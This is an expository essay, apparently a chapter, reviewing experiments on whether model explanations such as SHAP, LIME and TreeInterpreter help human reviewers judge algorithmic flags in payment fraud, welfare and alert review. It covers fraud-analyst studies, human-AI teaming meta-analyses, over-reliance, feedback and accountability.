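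MiDAS's rules were in some ways even easier to follow than Smart Check's. If the wages didn't match and the claimant didn't reply, the case was treated as fraud. People can judge a rule that simple without knowing its error rate. If an official had been required to explain to a judge, for each penalty, why an unanswered letter showed an intention to deceive, Brennan-Marquez's kind of scrutiny might have ended the practice within weeks. Instead, Michigan imposed the penalty first and left the claimant to ask for an explanation.

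Amsterdam went back to using its caseworkers. They are probably no more accurate than the model was meant to be, and the city had measured bias among them against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed publication several times.

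## Payment-fraud analysts with and without explanations

Amsterdam chose a welfare model whose reasons people could read, but the published accounts don't show whether knowing the reasons helped staff judge its flags. Researchers have tested this twice with fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer and decline those they think involve a stolen card. Declining a payment is the same kind of decision as opening a welfare investigation, though it does much less harm. Researchers can show analysts old payments, with or without an explanation, and count their mistakes by comparing their decisions with the known outcomes.

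In their earlier paper on public policy, Amarasinghe and colleagues write that such explanations might let a reviewer see when a prediction rests on seemingly unrelated facts and override it. The danger is that a false flag may also come with sensible-looking reasons.

### A score and six reasons

The retailer's model, a random forest that combines the predictions of many decision trees, scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. In late 2019, the system automatically approved payments scoring under 500, about 82% of the total, and declined those above 617, about 3%. Analysts mostly saw the payments in between, where the model's predictions were least certain. They could look at the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history.

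A feature-attribution explanation divides a score among the facts that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction, adds the facts about one payment one at a time, and records how far each fact moves the prediction. The order in which the facts are added affects the result, so SHAP averages each fact's effect over all possible orders.

Suppose a model gives the average payment a 10% risk of fraud and one particular payment 60%, and only two facts matter: the delivery address doesn't match the card, and the account is new. If SHAP adds the address first, the risk rises from 10% to 30%, and the new account then raises it to 60%. In the other order, the new account raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and the address then raises it to 60%. The address therefore adds 20 points in one order and 40 in the other, an average of 30. The new account adds 20 on average.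 Together they account for the 50 points by which this payment's risk exceeds the average.

These numbers show how the model used the facts. The explanation may direct the analyst's attention to something useful, but it adds no evidence about whether the buyer is a thief or somebody sending a present to his mother, because the analyst could already see both addresses.

Other methods divide the same score differently. TreeInterpreter follows the payment through each decision tree and credits each fact with the change in the prediction at the points where the tree uses it. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the payment, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared the top six facts from each method. SHAP and TreeInterpreter had only 53% of them in common on average. LIME used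 34 of the 111 available facts, and the fact it used most often appeared in 90% of its explanations.

### A first test, with half the payments fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues gave three professional analysts 1,300 payments from the uncertain range, selected so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most influential facts, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

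| | Payments | Correct decisions | Fraud missed | Honest customers blocked | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 64.1% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 75.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 68.9% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 74.5% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 73.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |

With the score, analysts worked about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. A drop that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the score had no effect. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, mainly because analysts blocked fewer honest customers, but none of the three types of explanation differed significantly from the score alone.

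The artificial mix of payments probably confused the analysts. When they saw only the score, they declined only about 22% of payments, although half were fraudulent. Declining 22% would have been more sensible in their normal work, where about 15% of such payments are fraudulent.

### A second test, closer to the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the only ones available. They used the real fraud rate of 15% and showed 500 payments in each condition. Analysts could also escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, who in real life might phone the customer. The researchers counted every escalated payment as correctly decided but added ten minutes to its decision time.

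They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing facts chosen at random from the model's inputs and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If the fake explanations worked as well as the real ones, any benefit from the real ones would have to come from something other than their content.

| | Correct decisions | Fraud missed | Honest customers blocked | Revenue lost to mistakes | Seconds per payment |
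|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 51.4% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 50.7% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 61.6% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 59.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 61.3% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random facts | 82.7% | 61.3% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 70.1% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

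This time analysts were more accurate with the score, almost entirely because they blocked fewer honest customers. Adding the real explanations did not significantly improve any measure of error further, and the fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

Analysts missed more fraud with explanations than with the score alone. But each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference for any one method was about eight cases and could be due to chance. Missed fraud rose by a similar amount with the fake explanations. The conditions ran one after another, and analysts tended to approve more payments as the experiment went on, so they may simply have become more lenient.

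An analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of the seven conditions. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated how much money the mistakes cost. They assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, because the customer may use another card and will usually come back. If all payments had the same value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, so the analysts' work was worth having. The explanations didn't make that work significantly better or worse.

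The explanations made analysts slower. Average time fell from 79 seconds to 51 when analysts got the score, then rose to 67 with SHAP explanations. About four-fifths of the time saved with the score came from fewer escalations, each counted as ten extra minutes. Practice should have made the later conditions faster, so the slowdown is fairly good evidence that analysts spent time reading the explanations.

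The analysts still felt better informed. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, the condition in which mistakes cost the most. They rated the fake explanations poorly, so they could tell something was wrong with them, but they made about equally good decisions with the fake explanations and the real ones.

### Why the two tests disagree

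Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the different fraud rates help explain why the score reduced accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. The change in fraud rate can't account for this on its own. At a fraud rate of 15%, the error rates from the first experiment would give an accuracy of 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. The score would still have reduced accuracy, unless the unusual mix of fraudulent and legitimate transactions had also changed how analysts made decisions.

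The score-only condition in the first experiment gave an odd result and covered only 200 payments. The findings that the score did harm and that explanations apparently undid it both depend on that condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the earlier paper found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but that paper reports no significant gain. The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and more realistic.

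Neither study is large enough to rule out a modest benefit. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) comes closer, though its participants were students instead of professionals. In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly predicted that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, and the researchers could rule out a difference of five percentage points or more. But the model used only five facts, so the students needed little help finding the important ones.

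### People and AI, together and apart

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many more people and tasks, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

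People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). As mentioned earlier, the result depended on which was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which people worked with AI systems that were right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI achieved alone. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

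The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as fraud analysts do. Tasks such as writing or making images showed an average gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers might do better to study something else. Moving on from explanations may be premature, because results varied so much between experiments that explanations could be helping in some tasks and hurting in others.

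### Persuasive explanations and checkable ones

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) shows how the help and harm from explanations can cancel out. In its experiments, about 100 online workers per condition judged beer or book reviews, or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. All the assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

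Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. Accuracy on the beer reviews was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions when it was wrong. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was good. For the law questions, the researchers had written a plausible argument for every possible answer, so even the AI's wrong answers came with one.

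The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves. The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice, but it didn't improve their overall accuracy, because they still had to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

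Explanations can reduce this kind of over-reliance if they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

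In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In hard mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance. They helped more when they were easier to follow. People also accepted wrong answers less often when a correct answer paid more.

Explanations suit mazes because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. A fraud analyst who reads that the delivery address raised the score can confirm that the addresses differ, but still has to work out why they differ and whether the payment is fraudulent.

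Another approach is to make people think before they see the explanation, for example by making them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, earlier research found that such measures made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. That research also found that people performed best under the arrangements they liked least.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier studies. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but when people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, the explanations offered little information they weren't already using. The retailer's experienced analysts may also have been using most of the information in the explanations already. If so, novices might gain more from the same explanations, although neither fraud experiment tested that.

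### Learning when the explanation is wrong

The analysts in the second fraud experiment also pointed out that they normally receive regular feedback, including examples of payments they got wrong. They received none in the experiment, so they couldn't learn which explanations to trust.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the interval around that estimate includes zero.

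This is a promising explanation for the mixed results, but the evidence is limited. The favourable estimate comes from 24 results, and no experiment had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Everyone in the experiments with beer reviews, book reviews and law questions got feedback after each answer. They did well with the AI's help, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

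Feedback in practice is also lopsided. Like bail judges, analysts mostly hear about false negatives, because a cardholder will dispute a fraudulent charge but a blocked customer may just shop elsewhere.

### Answering for the decision

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to follow a wrong instruction without checking it against other information. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied whether people would check more carefully if they had to answer for the result. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried accountability as a remedy with two groups of people.

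In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Imposing accountability on the pilots didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but this doesn't show that accountability made them careful, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible.

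In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The pilots may have shown no such effect because airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes.

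Accountability can also give people a reason to avoid explanations. In the experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of who would repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An explanation can thus reveal a reason to reject even an accurate prediction, which is much of what Brennan-Marquez wants from it, but only if the official chooses to read it.

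A ready-made explanation may also weaken a duty to give reasons, because the reviewer can copy it. The New York officers at least had to write their own account of each stop. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank whose investigators don't interact with the model that prioritises alerts. They are supposed to reach their own conclusions, and they write a comment when they close each case. They also use some information the model doesn't have.

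### Alert review since 2025

More recent systems often give analysts a written explanation instead of six coloured facts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on software that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money. Three full-time analysts worked with its alerts and explanations for a month. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the old rule-based system to over 89%.

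The new system changed both the choice of alerts and the explanations, so better alerts alone could account for the rise in the share that were worthwhile. If the analysts themselves decided which alerts were worthwhile, as is usual, a persuasive explanation could also raise that share even if no more of the accounts belonged to money mules.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) reports a small randomised study of how well analysts detect companies that exaggerate their use of AI. Fourteen analysts at two securities regulators worked either with their standard tools alone or with added reports that set out the evidence on each of a company's claims. Those with the reports caught 28 percentage points more of the true cases and worked 43% faster. Their false positive rate didn't differ significantly, but a study of 14 people could easily miss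 a real difference. Because the comparison group had no AI help, the study can't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of the AI's detection.

*ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of computer-security alerts, comes closer to isolating the value of guidance. Pointing reviewers to the relevant features raised their accuracy from 65% to 87%. Most of the gain came from false positives, which no reviewers recognised without help and about 54% recognised with it. The percentages suggest that each condition had only 13 participants, so that 54% is about seven people. Accuracy was still 65% with another version, which participants felt gave them two competing displays, one with all the features and one with only the relevant ones.

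Other studies measure only what reviewers think of an explanation. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that traced a path between transactions over lists of features. A path may well be easier to check, but this preference doesn't show that it improves decisions, since the retailer's analysts felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve theirs.

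Some firms may hope to replace human reviewers with a language model that investigates cases and explains its decisions. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested one on simulated payments that a fraud classifier had scored as uncertain. The language model was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier's own threshold. When the two disagreed, the language model was usually wrong, but it gave a coherent rationale each time. *Beyond Accuracy*, the September 2026 study of machine reviewers, found that the extra false alarms that came with more detailed records were concentrated in three of the five language models. The worst model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%.
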